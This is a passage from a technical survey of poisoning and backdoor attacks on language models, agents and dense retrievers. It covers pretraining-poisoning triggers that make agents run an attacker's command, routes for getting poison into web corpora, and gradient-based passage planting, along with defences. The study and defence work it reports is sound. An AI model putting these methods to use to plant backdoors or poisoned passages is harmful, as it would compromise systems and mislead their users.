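The backdoor in the main pretraining result only makes a model produce gibberish, but Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful one during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples required barely changed when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps as a contractor.

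For a dataset of n examples with β poisoned ones, their fitted equation for the success rate is

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

According to this equation, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the results about as well.

Experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same overall result, but the number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model. With 1,000 examples and the language-switching backdoor, the number needed to exceed 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest value. The number is therefore nearly constant only with respect to the amount of clean data.

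*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of fine-tuning backdoors, notes that small numbers of poisoned examples often sufficed in earlier work too. This support is weaker than it seems, because the earlier studies that Souly and colleagues reviewed did not test how the mix of clean and poisoned data affected success.

### Backdoors that run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour. Their models act as agents that write commands for a user's computer, and the backdoor makes them write one that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data.

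One trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would process it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything. The poisoned documents came in two forms. "Demonstrations" were chats in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. "Declarations" were ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact.

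At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the 4-billion-parameter model poisoned with declarations, the file-path trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. The success rate for a single attempt with declarations was 50.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites a learned way of responding but doesn't correct a false belief.

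The rare string succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts, again with 32 attempts. But the two triggers can't be compared directly, because the file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded program is natural, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks. The researchers also report no test of the same set-up requests with harmless file paths, so the requests themselves may have caused part of the 92.7% success rate.

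Larger models were more vulnerable on average. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Models of all three sizes trained on 100 billion tokens, so they received the same amount of poison.

### Does 250 hold for harmful behaviour?

Hu and colleagues also tested fixed numbers of declarations, and the results don't support 250 as a general threshold. The table shows success with the rare string after all the later training. A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. A dash marks a combination they didn't test.

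| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The file-path trigger also failed with 250 documents at all three sizes. These documents were about 200 tokens each, much shorter than those in the gibberish experiments, so 250 of them had only 50,000 tokens. The 2,500-document tests are closer in total length, at 500,000 tokens, but success was still very low. The 1.4% corresponds to roughly 22 of 32,000 attempts.

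With 50,000 documents, success varied between models but did not rise steadily with model size. However, each entry in the table comes from a single training run, and results can vary widely between runs by chance. In three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at a 0.1% poisoning rate, success with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The table is good evidence that getting a model to run a command after clean later training takes more poison than getting it to produce gibberish straight after pretraining, but it is too noisy to show how the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the size of the corpus.

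In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences between well-known companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. At a fixed poisoning rate, the effect on pretrained models stayed roughly stable from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, so the effect should have grown if only the count mattered. The effect may already have been close to its maximum, but the result fits the idea that clean text competes with poisoned text on familiar topics.

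### Getting text into a corpus

All these training experiments start with poison already in the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could put it there. Some image-text datasets contain only captions and web addresses, so each user downloads the pictures later. An attacker can buy one of the listed domains after it expires and serve different pictures from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of two such datasets, about the share used in an earlier backdoor attack on image-text models. This method doesn't work when the publisher distributes a saved copy of the text.

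Wikipedia distributes snapshots of its articles, but it copies the articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so an attacker would edit an article just before it is copied. The poisoned text then stays in the snapshot even after someone corrects the live page.

Zhang and colleagues report a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so they calculate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data. The share may be much lower in newer datasets. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, which was used to train a later OLMo model, and 6.5% of that is only 0.004%. This would make an attack harder if it required a fixed percentage of the training data, but if it required 250 documents, the attacker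 could still alter far more articles than she needed.

Graf and colleagues also studied comment sections, which exist on many kinds of website. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the attack by replacing real comments with short poisoned questions and answers. The chance that poison on a random page would reach the training data was

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%.

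The first figure is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of those comments that survive text extraction, and the third is the share of the resulting pages that pass the filters. At this rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus, or about 6,300 if they only tried pages with comments.

Both numbers are probably too low for a real attack. The sampled pages were all already in the archive, but an attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect. The calculation also doesn't account for moderators who delete spam. The target of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish, while the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words of normal English, so it may not be valid to combine the comments' survival rate with that target.

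There is some evidence that planted text reaches training sources outside the laboratory. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl. DFRLab considers the network almost certainly intended to influence language models. The finding does not show that this material changed any model's answers.

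### Filtering the text

If an attack needs only a small number of poisoned documents, and that number doesn't grow with the corpus, a defender has to catch almost all poisoned documents or make it difficult to plant them on a large scale. An attacker who plants 25,000 would still get 250 past a filter that removes 99% of them.

Gibberish is the easiest kind of poison to catch, because a language model can flag its unusually high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues expect such filters to miss most of their belief-manipulation and context-extraction documents, which are in normal English. Hu and colleagues' declarations, which were the more effective form of poison, should be hard to filter for the same reason. The results on gibberish may therefore understate how hard it will be to filter the attacks that matter most.

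Some developers rewrite web text with a language model before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A good rewrite should preserve a document's meaning, so it can't be expected to remove poison that is a plausible statement.

Other defences act when the data is collected. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking Wikipedia snapshots in a random order, or delaying new edits so that moderators have time to revert them. If a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, its publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each file so that users can check that the file hasn't changed. The publishers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks. A hash won't help if the file was already poisoned when the publisher first collected it.

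### Training on clean data afterwards

Further pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly. Some of the backdoor usually remained after at least 1,700 more updates, and the amount depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into the earlier batches.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues taught their poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and about 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test was easier than a real defence because the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, whereas a developer may not know what a hidden trigger does.

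General training as a helpful and harmless assistant removed the jailbreaking behaviour in the 2024 experiments but not the gibberish. In the company-preference experiments, SFT removed more of the poison's effect from larger models, leaving about 40% of it at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. The command-running backdoor showed the opposite trend with size, and SFT made it easier to activate. In the 4-billion-parameter model, success with the file-path trigger rose from 30.2% before SFT to 92.0% after it, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger. The rise probably occurred because the model first had to learn the chat format.

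Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what the agent may do. These defenses don't require finding the poison or guessing the trigger, because the attack must eventually produce a suspicious command. They don't stop a poisoned chatbot from simply recommending the attacker's product.

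## Text embedding models: passages planted in a search collection

A search system can return a poisoned passage without retraining as soon as the passage enters its collection, whereas poisoned training text affects a language model only if someone trains the model on it.

Dense retrieval searches a collection by comparing meanings instead of matching words. A transformer turns every passage in the collection into an embedding in advance. When a user enters a query, a transformer embeds it too, and the system returns the passages with the most similar embeddings. Similarity is either the cosine of the angle between two embeddings or their dot product, which is the cosine multiplied by both lengths. Many chatbots also use dense retrieval to find passages to add to their prompts, so a planted passage can change a chatbot's answer.

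In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds passages to the collection without changing the model, perhaps by editing a wiki or posting on a forum. She wants the passages to rank highly for queries whose exact wording she can't predict.

### One passage for many queries

Suppose two queries have embeddings of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). A planted passage with its embedding at (0.866, 0.5) is midway between them and has a cosine similarity of 0.866 to both. If the best genuine passage for each query scores 0.8, the planted passage ranks first for both, even if it doesn't answer either query.

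A third query at 120 degrees is at right angles to this passage, so their similarity is zero. Moving the passage to 60 degrees gives scores of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 for the three queries. The passage then wins only the middle query, so the attacker needs a second passage.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, therefore use k-means to group a sample of queries and write one passage per group. For a group of n queries, they look for the passage a that will

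maximise (1/n) Σ E_q(qᵢ)·E_p(a),

where E_q embeds queries and E_p embeds passages. This average equals the dot product of the passage's embedding with the group's mean query embedding. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, used that shortcut to cut the time needed to make a passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes.

### Finding words that match a vector

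The attacker can easily calculate the vector she wants, but she can submit only text. She could change an image's pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a small step away from one token's vector usually doesn't land on another token's vector. Trying every replacement takes too long, because a passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow 1.5 million single-token changes, and each one requires running the encoder.

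Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, a 2018 method that uses the gradient to estimate which changes are worth trying. The encoder starts by looking up a vector e for each token. If g is the gradient of the similarity with respect to the vector at one position, replacing token t with t' changes the similarity by approximately

(e_t' − e_t)·g.

For example, suppose the current token has the vector (0.2, 0.1) and g is (0.4, −0.2). A candidate at (1.0, 0.5) has an estimated gain of 0.24, and one at (0.5, −1.0) has an estimated gain of 0.34. A single matrix multiplication gives these estimates for the whole vocabulary.

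The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. At each step, the attacker therefore picks a random position, runs the encoder on the 100 most promising replacements and keeps the best if it raises the similarity. Zhong and colleagues started from a random passage and took 5,000 steps. The resulting passages were strings of mostly unrelated words with a few relevant ones, such as "rookie" and "bulls" in a passage aimed at basketball questions.

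### Success on unseen queries

The main test used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The attacker had the training queries, and the researchers measured how often a planted passage reached the top 20 for other queries. Contriever was trained by contrastive learning without labelled query-passage pairs. Contriever-ms is the same model fine-tuned on labelled pairs, and the other three retrievers were also trained on labelled pairs.

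| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on this dataset | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every retriever.

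Li and colleagues mostly reproduced the original results, except on Contriever-ms. A single planted passage succeeded on 48.4% of queries rather than the original 0.5%, and they suspect a typo in the original. One typo can't explain the disagreement, because their rates for this model were higher in all six tests. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, 50 planted passages succeeded on 95.3% of queries rather than 34.9%. The original figures therefore made labelled training look more protective than it was.

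Passages made for Wikipedia questions also fooled Contriever on 94.1% of finance queries, but they almost never worked on a different retriever. They had no effect on BM25, a standard method that matches words.

An attacker may not need sample queries. Li and colleagues targeted groups of ordinary passages instead. They planted passages amounting to 0.01% of each of two small collections, and the attack succeeded on over 80% of queries for both Contriever models. In the smaller collection, that was a single passage. The same attack had little effect on DPR.

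### Why Contriever is so vulnerable

All these retrievers score passages by dot product, so a longer embedding can score higher. In the example with three queries, a planted passage at 60 degrees outscores the genuine passages on only one query if its embedding has length 1. At length 2, it scores 1, 2 and 1, above the genuine passages' 0.8 on all three.

Against Contriever, the embeddings of planted passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. Against Dragon+, a more robust retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. Figures in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) suggest the same explanation for ANCE. Adding optimised text to a message raised its average dot product with a target query from 0.46 to 3.45 on Contriever, but only from 698 to 719 on ANCE. ANCE normalises its output in the last layer, which probably leaves an attacker little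 room to lengthen an embedding.

Labels may also help because training on labelled pairs pulls queries towards the passages that answer them. If this raised the genuine passages' scores in the first example from 0.8 to 0.9, the planted passage at 0.866 would no longer rank first. But Contriever-ms had such training and remained almost as vulnerable as Contriever, so how much embeddings can be lengthened seems to matter more.

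A defender can remove most of this advantage by shortening any embedding that exceeds a fixed length. A limit of 1.75 reduced the success rate of 50 planted passages against Contriever from 99.4% to 0.6%, and lowered ordinary retrieval accuracy from 56.7% to 53.4%.

### GASLITE: promoting a message on one topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif consider an attacker who wants people searching for a particular topic to see her message. Each planted passage begins with that message, followed by 100 tokens chosen to raise its rank. Their attack, GASLITE, chooses tokens that move the passage's embedding toward the mean query embedding. To improve the search for these tokens, it replaces up to 20 per step and averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the passage, which makes its estimates of each replacement's effect more reliable.

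GASLITE also checks that the encoder will process the tokens the attack chose. An attacker might pick the tokens "th" and "ere", but a search system receives the text "there" and may treat it as one token. The 2023 attack had no such check, and its original tests assumed the attacker could input tokens directly, so its success rates are probably higher than an attacker who can submit only text would achieve.

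The table shows how often a planted passage reached the top ten for unseen MS MARCO queries. The first test averages results over eight topics, such as vaccines and mortgages, and the attacker has half of the queries on each topic. The second test covers queries on all subjects.

| Retriever | Similarity | One topic, 10 passages | All subjects, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100.0% | 93.6% |
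| Contriever-ms | Dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% |

The single-topic rates average 64%, compared with 16% for the 2023 attack and 1% for pasting in sample queries. Ten passages make up about 0.0001% of the collection.

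Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are more vulnerable than cosine models, but that conclusion depends heavily on the two Contriever models. Without them, the single-topic average is 58% for dot-product models and 52% for cosine models, and two of the cosine models did worse than ANCE.

Cosine similarity ignores embedding length, so length can't explain why E5 is easier to attack than MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif point to anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. Even unrelated texts have similar embeddings in E5, so one planted passage may be close to many queries. But crowding also brings genuine passages closer to those queries, so it helps the attacker only if the planted passage gains more similarity than the genuine ones do. The researchers leave open whether anisotropy causes the difference.

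They also tested the attack on a chatbot set up in OpenWebUI, a popular chat program, to answer questions from the seven Harry Potter books. They inserted ten hostile passages about Harry that they had made earlier for MS MARCO queries. The program retrieved a planted passage for 13 of 20 questions, and 7 answers turned negative towards him. When they inserted the hostile message without the optimised text, the program retrieved it once and gave no negative answers.

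### Newer embedding models

Many recent retrievers are built from large language models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested six of them with the faster version of the 2023 attack. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, 50 planted passages reached the top 20 for 99.5% of queries with Contriever but only 11.0% with Qwen3. Linq had the highest rate of the six, at 43.8%. GTE had a success rate of zero in every test.

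These models look much safer, but part of the difference may come from using a weak attack, as in some of the experiments on autoencoders. With only ten planted passages, GASLITE succeeded on 43.0% of single-topic queries against the smallest Qwen3 model. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a single topic is an easier target and larger Qwen3 models were generally harder to attack. GTE's perfect score in particular needs a test with a stronger attack.

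The 2026 study also found that retrievers with more crowded embeddings were easier to poison on MS MARCO, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven models. It reports no comparable link on the other two datasets. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings out, but this didn't make it consistently more robust to typos or rewording. They did not test the retrained model against planted passages, so spreading out the embeddings might still help against those.

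In every combination tested, passages made for one retriever reached the top 20 results on another for less than 1% of queries. This protects a system only if the attacker can't work with the same model. Many embedding models are free to download, and *TROPT* (2026) describes an attack that needs only API access to a proprietary one. The attack tries random changes to the passages instead of following gradients. Across the two models tested, ten passages reached the top results for 72% to 76% of queries about Harry Potter.

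### Natural wording and rank

As with poisoned training text, a perplexity filter easily catches gibberish. In the 2023 study, the language model GPT-2 separated planted passages from genuine ones almost perfectly. To get past such a filter, Ben-Tov and Sharif changed GASLITE's aim to

maximise similarity − α · log(perplexity),

where α sets how much natural wording matters. They also limited the search to tokens that GPT-2 considers likely.

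Suppose α is 0.025. A gibberish passage with a similarity of 0.97 and a log-perplexity of 9 scores 0.745. A more natural passage with a similarity of 0.93 and a log-perplexity of 5 scores 0.805, so the attacker picks it. But if the tenth-best genuine passage has a similarity of 0.95, only the gibberish would have made the top ten.

In the tests on E5, the more natural passages kept most of the attack's success after filtering. The filter was lenient, since it removed only passages with higher perplexity than any genuine one. A stricter threshold would catch more planted passages but also discard some real ones. A careful reader could still notice the strange wording, such as one passage's claim that "Harry Potter has not been in any books".

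Avoiding a length check reduced the attack's success much more. On Contriever-ms, where the attack depends on long embeddings, a version that kept them short succeeded on only 9.6% of queries after filtering, compared with 99.9% for the original attack without a filter.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a newer attack that plants fluent passages. In a collection of five million passages, the planted ones reached the top ten for 79.3% of queries. The poisoning rate was 0.069%, or about 3,450 passages, far more than GASLITE's ten. The result shows that fluent passages can rank highly, but the two attacks had different targets, so comparing them doesn't measure how much requiring fluency weakens an attack.

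Simple filters alone did not stop that attack. The best protection came from adding a reranker, which processes the query and passage together, and limiting how much any one passage can influence the chatbot's answer. Reranking makes sense because a passage whose embedding lies midway between those of many queries may not answer any of them. Attackers can adapt to rerankers too, and *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes another reranking defence, notes that adaptive attacks weaken many existing defences.

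Another option is to paraphrase documents before retrieval. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that this can stop some kinds of poisoning attack. As with rewritten training text, paraphrasing should work better on gibberish than on fluent passages.

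## How the attacks compare across model types

An attacker's options depend on what the model returns and on which part of its data, training or input she can reach.

| Attack group | Output attacked | Reference output | Access needed | Size of change | Measure of success | Best-tested defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-linkage, Ward and k-means clustering | Grouping of the whole dataset | Clustering before the attack | The dataset and a way to add or alter points | One altered point, or 0.2–5% added points | Distance between clusterings; points moved | Convex clustering, against altered points only |
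| Deep clustering | Cluster probabilities | Clean probabilities | Probably the model's gradients; or training images | L2 norm of 0.03–0.22 on CIFAR-10; or 5–20% of training images | NMI; accuracy | Distillation from a clean teacher |
| Variational autoencoders | Reconstruction | Target's latent code, or clean reconstruction | Model weights | L2 norm of about 3 on handwritten digits | Distance to the target or clean reconstruction | Monte Carlo correction of the code |
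| GANs | Image from triggered noise; links between features | Target picture; chosen correlation | Model weights; or training images | No training data (ReD, ReX); about 10% of images to change a correlation | Distance to target; FID; correlation | Copying the generator on ordinary noise |
| Diffusion backdoors | Image from triggered noise or a triggered prompt | Target picture or concept | Usually control of training | From no training data to all of it | Error or success rate; FID | Trigger recovery (noise); noise-consistency checks (prompts) |
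| Images altered before training | Later pictures of a style, person or concept | Another style or concept | Her own pictures and a surrogate encoder | LPIPS limit of 0.05 (Glaze); about 100 pictures per concept (Nightshade) | Human ratings; response to prompts | Image processing; LightShed |
| Image encoders | Embedding | Clean embedding, or that of another image or phrase | Public weights, training images or control of training | L-infinity norm of about 8/255; or three captioned images to about 1% of the data | Later classifier's accuracy; success rate | Comparison with other encoders |
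| Language models | Next tokens | Text the attacker wrote | A way to publish text | 250 documents for gibberish, far more for commands | Perplexity; share of prompts | Clean training aimed at the unwanted behaviour |
| Text embedding models | Ranking of passages | Average query embedding | The collection and usually the retriever's weights | 1–500 passages | Share of queries with a planted passage near the top | Length limits; perplexity filters |

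### Which attacks researchers have studied

In *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Mohus and Li (2023) systematically reviewed attacks on several kinds of unsupervised model. They collected 9,129 records by searching four databases and then, in two rounds, following the references and citations of the papers they kept. After removing duplicates and papers that were off topic, published before 2011 or weak on an 11-question quality check, they had 86 left. Of these, 42 cover GANs, 25 autoencoders and 10 clustering. The others deal with image upscaling or with classifiers that rely on an unsupervised model, and some papers fall into more than one category.

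The typical attack differs by model type. About 15 of the autoencoder papers study perturbations, and 6 of the clustering papers study poisoning. Only 6 of the GAN papers study poisoning, while 33 deal with privacy, for example by testing whether a particular record was in the training data. Nineteen of those 33 propose protections without describing a specific attack.

Part of this pattern follows from how the models work, since a plain GAN has no input image to perturb and ordinary clustering has no separate test phase. The search also shaped the pattern, because its query named clustering, autoencoders and GANs, along with unsupervised learning in general. The query found only six of 13 relevant papers that the researchers already knew, although following citations may have recovered some of the rest.

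Some of the review's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract says that most research focuses on privacy attacks, but the counts for each model type add up to at most 39 privacy papers out of 86. The breakdown of attackers' goals for clustering (68%, 20% and 12%) is identical to the one for autoencoders. The clustering figures must be a copying error, because 68% of ten papers is not a whole number.

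The review's last search was in August 2022, so it predates nearly all the work on backdoored diffusion models, poisoned pretraining text and planted search passages. Its main categories don't include diffusion models or transformers. Some newer reviews are narrower. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) compares threat models and defences in detail, but only for contrastive learning.

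### Is the compressed representation the weak point?

Four of the nine groups include attacks that aim at a latent code or an embedding, which might suggest that compression makes a model fragile. The latent attack on autoencoders gives this some support, since matching the target's code often worked better than matching its pixels.

There are too many exceptions to say that a model's compressed representation is generally its weakest point. The output attack did far more damage than the latent attack to DRAW without attention. In depth estimation, a perturbation built for the task raised the error more than one that only moved the embedding. Single-linkage clustering has no compressed representation, yet two added images were enough to break up its clusters.

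Convenience better explains why these attacks are popular. An attacker who changes an embedding doesn't need to know what a later classifier does with it, and can often leave a slow or awkward decoder out of the calculation. Mohus and Li also observe that attackers target whichever part of an autoencoder they can access. If the autoencoder cleans up photographs, the attacker perturbs the photograph. But some radio systems use the encoder as the transmitter and the decoder as the receiver, so the latent code is the transmitted signal, and an attacker can jam the decoder without touching the input.

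### Control of training and the amount of poison

Suppose a share p of the training examples is poisoned, and each poisoned example counts w times as much as a clean one. Training then minimises

(1 − p) · clean loss + p · w · poisoned loss,

where each loss is an average. A data-only attacker is stuck with w = 1. An attacker who writes the loss can set w = 99, and at a poisoning rate of 1% the two parts then have equal weight (0.99 each). A low poisoning rate therefore means little when the attacker also controls training. ReD, ReX and EvilEdit go further and need no training data at all.

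In these experiments, backdoors planted by attackers who controlled training were sometimes more reliable than data-only backdoors and sometimes less. In the Stable Diffusion benchmark, the one data-only attack was far less reliable than BadT2I at adding a picture to images. Among image encoders, Carlini and Terzis's data-only attack worked more often than BadEncoder. The 250-document result shows that an attacker who can only publish text may succeed with a very small share of the data.

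Control over training seems to matter most for precision. An attacker who has it can tie an arbitrary output to an arbitrary trigger and add a loss term that preserves the model's other behavior. An attacker who can only poison the data has to find an association that ordinary training will reinforce, and her success depends on how much data she poisons. On ImageNet-10, for example, the backdoor in deep clustering had little effect at a poisoning rate of 5% and much more at 20%.

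### Training objective or architecture?

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) come closest to a controlled test in *ASSET*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 and trained encoders on it with SimCLR, MoCo V3 and BYOL, which are forms of contrastive learning, and with MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They then trained a classifier on each encoder's embeddings, using clean labelled data.

Two of the triggers were visible patches on 5% of the training images. The third, from CTRL, was a faint frequency pattern on 1% of the images. It exploits the way contrastive learning matches altered copies of an image. For the patches, the table shows how many of roughly 4,400 test images ended up in the attacker's class.

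| Training method | No poison | Checkerboard patch | Coloured square | CTRL success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 79 | 403 | 434 | 61.4% |
| MoCo V3 | 83 | 411 | 374 | 56.3% |
| BYOL | 50 | 455 | 446 | 39.7% |
| MAE | 70 | 83 | 104 | 15.9% |

(Other tables in the paper put the patches on 0.5% of the images. That can't be right, because one detector found 0.08% of the poisoned images, which is two images out of 2,500 but a fifth of an image out of 250.)

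MAE was much harder to poison with each of the three triggers. This makes sense because a trigger helps a contrastive encoder match two copies of an image, while learning to fill in hidden patches does less to make a network group all triggered images together.

MAE may have run on a different network from the contrastive methods. The paper's general settings list only ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, but masked autoencoders normally use vision transformers. The paper also reports a success rate of 81.4% for CTRL on SimCLR in another table, 20 points higher than here. The contrastive methods differ from each other by about that much or less, so only the gap between SimCLR and MAE is clearly too large to be variation between runs.

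*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also finds fundamental differences between backdoors in contrastive and supervised models, which fits an explanation based on the training objective. Architecture alone explains little about which attack will work. Language models and text retrievers are both transformers, but an attacker poisons a language model by getting text into its training data and a retriever by adding a passage to the corpus it searches after training.

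A model's training objective explains its vulnerability to perturbations and planted passages less well, because models with the same objective can differ in other ways that affect how vulnerable they are. Among text retrievers, how far an attacker could lengthen embeddings seemed to matter more than whether the model was trained on labelled pairs. In VAEs, the amount of encoder noise and the number of latent layers also matter.

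### Why the sizes have no common scale

A perturbation norm measures how much one input changes, but not how many inputs the attacker has to alter, which may be one photograph or a whole collection. A poisoning rate gives the share of examples that were altered, without measuring how much each one changed. A document count doesn't reflect the length of the documents or the size of the corpus.

Even two poisoning rates may be impossible to rank, because the order can depend on whether they count images or pixels. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019) trained image-processing networks to turn red traffic lights green. For a network that removes raindrops from pictures, they altered 6.25% of the images and 0.103% of the pixels. For one that enlarges pictures, they altered 20% of the images, about three times the share, but only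 0.008% of the pixels, about a thirteenth of the share.

The number of passes through the data also matters. Pan and colleagues trained SimCLR for 600 passes, so the 500 images with the CTRL trigger appeared 300,000 times in total. A language model usually processes each pretraining document only once or a few times. Comparing 500 images with 250 documents is therefore almost no evidence of which model learns a backdoor more easily.

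A higher poisoning rate doesn't necessarily make an attack easier to detect. Pan and colleagues tested spectral signatures, a method that looks for poisoned examples along the direction in which a model's internal features vary most. Against one trigger in a supervised classifier, it missed all 25 poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but only 6 of 2,500 at 5%. At 50%, it missed 9,568 of 25,000, because poisoned examples no longer look unusual when they make up half the data.

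The attacks can be roughly compared by price. An attacker can compare $60 for expired web domains with the price of a day on a GPU, but neither figure includes the access an attack may require, which she may not be able to buy.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A comparison should first give every attacker the same capability. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) ranks capabilities from weak to strong: reading data, injecting new data, modifying existing data and corrupting the system's logic. Planting passages in a search collection requires only injecting new data, while ReX requires corrupting the system's logic. If ReX succeeds more often, the reason may be its attacker's greater capability rather than any difference between a generator and a retriever.

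Comparisons across model types should also give the attacker the same knowledge of each system, because Mohus and Li found that all kinds of attack work noticeably better when the attacker knows more. The same effort should go into each attack as well. Some autoencoders looked robust mainly because the search for perturbations was weak, and the same may be true of the newest text retrievers.

The experiment also needs an outcome that is comparable across models, such as whether a classifier labels a picture of a dog containing the trigger as a banana. Researchers could apply this test to contrastive encoders, masked autoencoders and the encoder half of a VAE, all using the same network and trained for the same number of passes over the same poisoned images. This comparison would show the effect of the training objective, and changing only the network would show the effect of the architecture.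 To separate the effect of training control from that of the amount of poison, they could plant the same backdoor at several poisoning rates and vary the weight w at each rate.

Each test would need to try the same trigger on a clean model, since some triggers confuse a model even without poisoning. It would also need several training runs, since runs with the same settings gave very different results in the command-running experiments.

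Some attacks can't sensibly be compared on a single measure. A GAN that draws a devil's face and a search engine that returns an advertisement fail in different ways, and scoring both with the same percentage would hide the difference.

### Defences against perturbations

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, carries over fairly easily because the model's clean output can replace the label. The developer can

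minimise training loss + λ · max distance(f(x + δ), f(x)), with δ inside a fixed limit.

The formula has to include the training loss, because otherwise a model could make the second term zero by returning the same output for every input. Mohus and Li found studies of adversarial training for autoencoders, clustering, GANs and image upscaling. Adversarial training often made the models more robust to the attack used in training, but some autoencoder and clustering studies found worse performance on clean data, and the protection didn't always extend to other perturbations. There is also little reason to expect adversarial training to remove a backdoor, since a search for small changes is unlikely to find a trigger such as a large patch or a rare word.

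Mohus and Li treat smoothing as another name for gradient masking, which hides the gradients an attacker would follow. They report that smoothing helped autoencoders noticeably against white-box attacks but only slightly against black-box ones. This is consistent with the weakness still being there, because a black-box attacker doesn't need the model's gradients.

However, the review puts certifiably robust VAEs under the same heading. These models limit how fast the output can change with the input, so their guarantee holds whatever search method the attacker uses. This kind of smoothing should help any model with continuous inputs. It is harder to apply to text, where the attacker replaces whole tokens and changing even one word may be a large change.

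### Removing a backdoor by pruning or distillation

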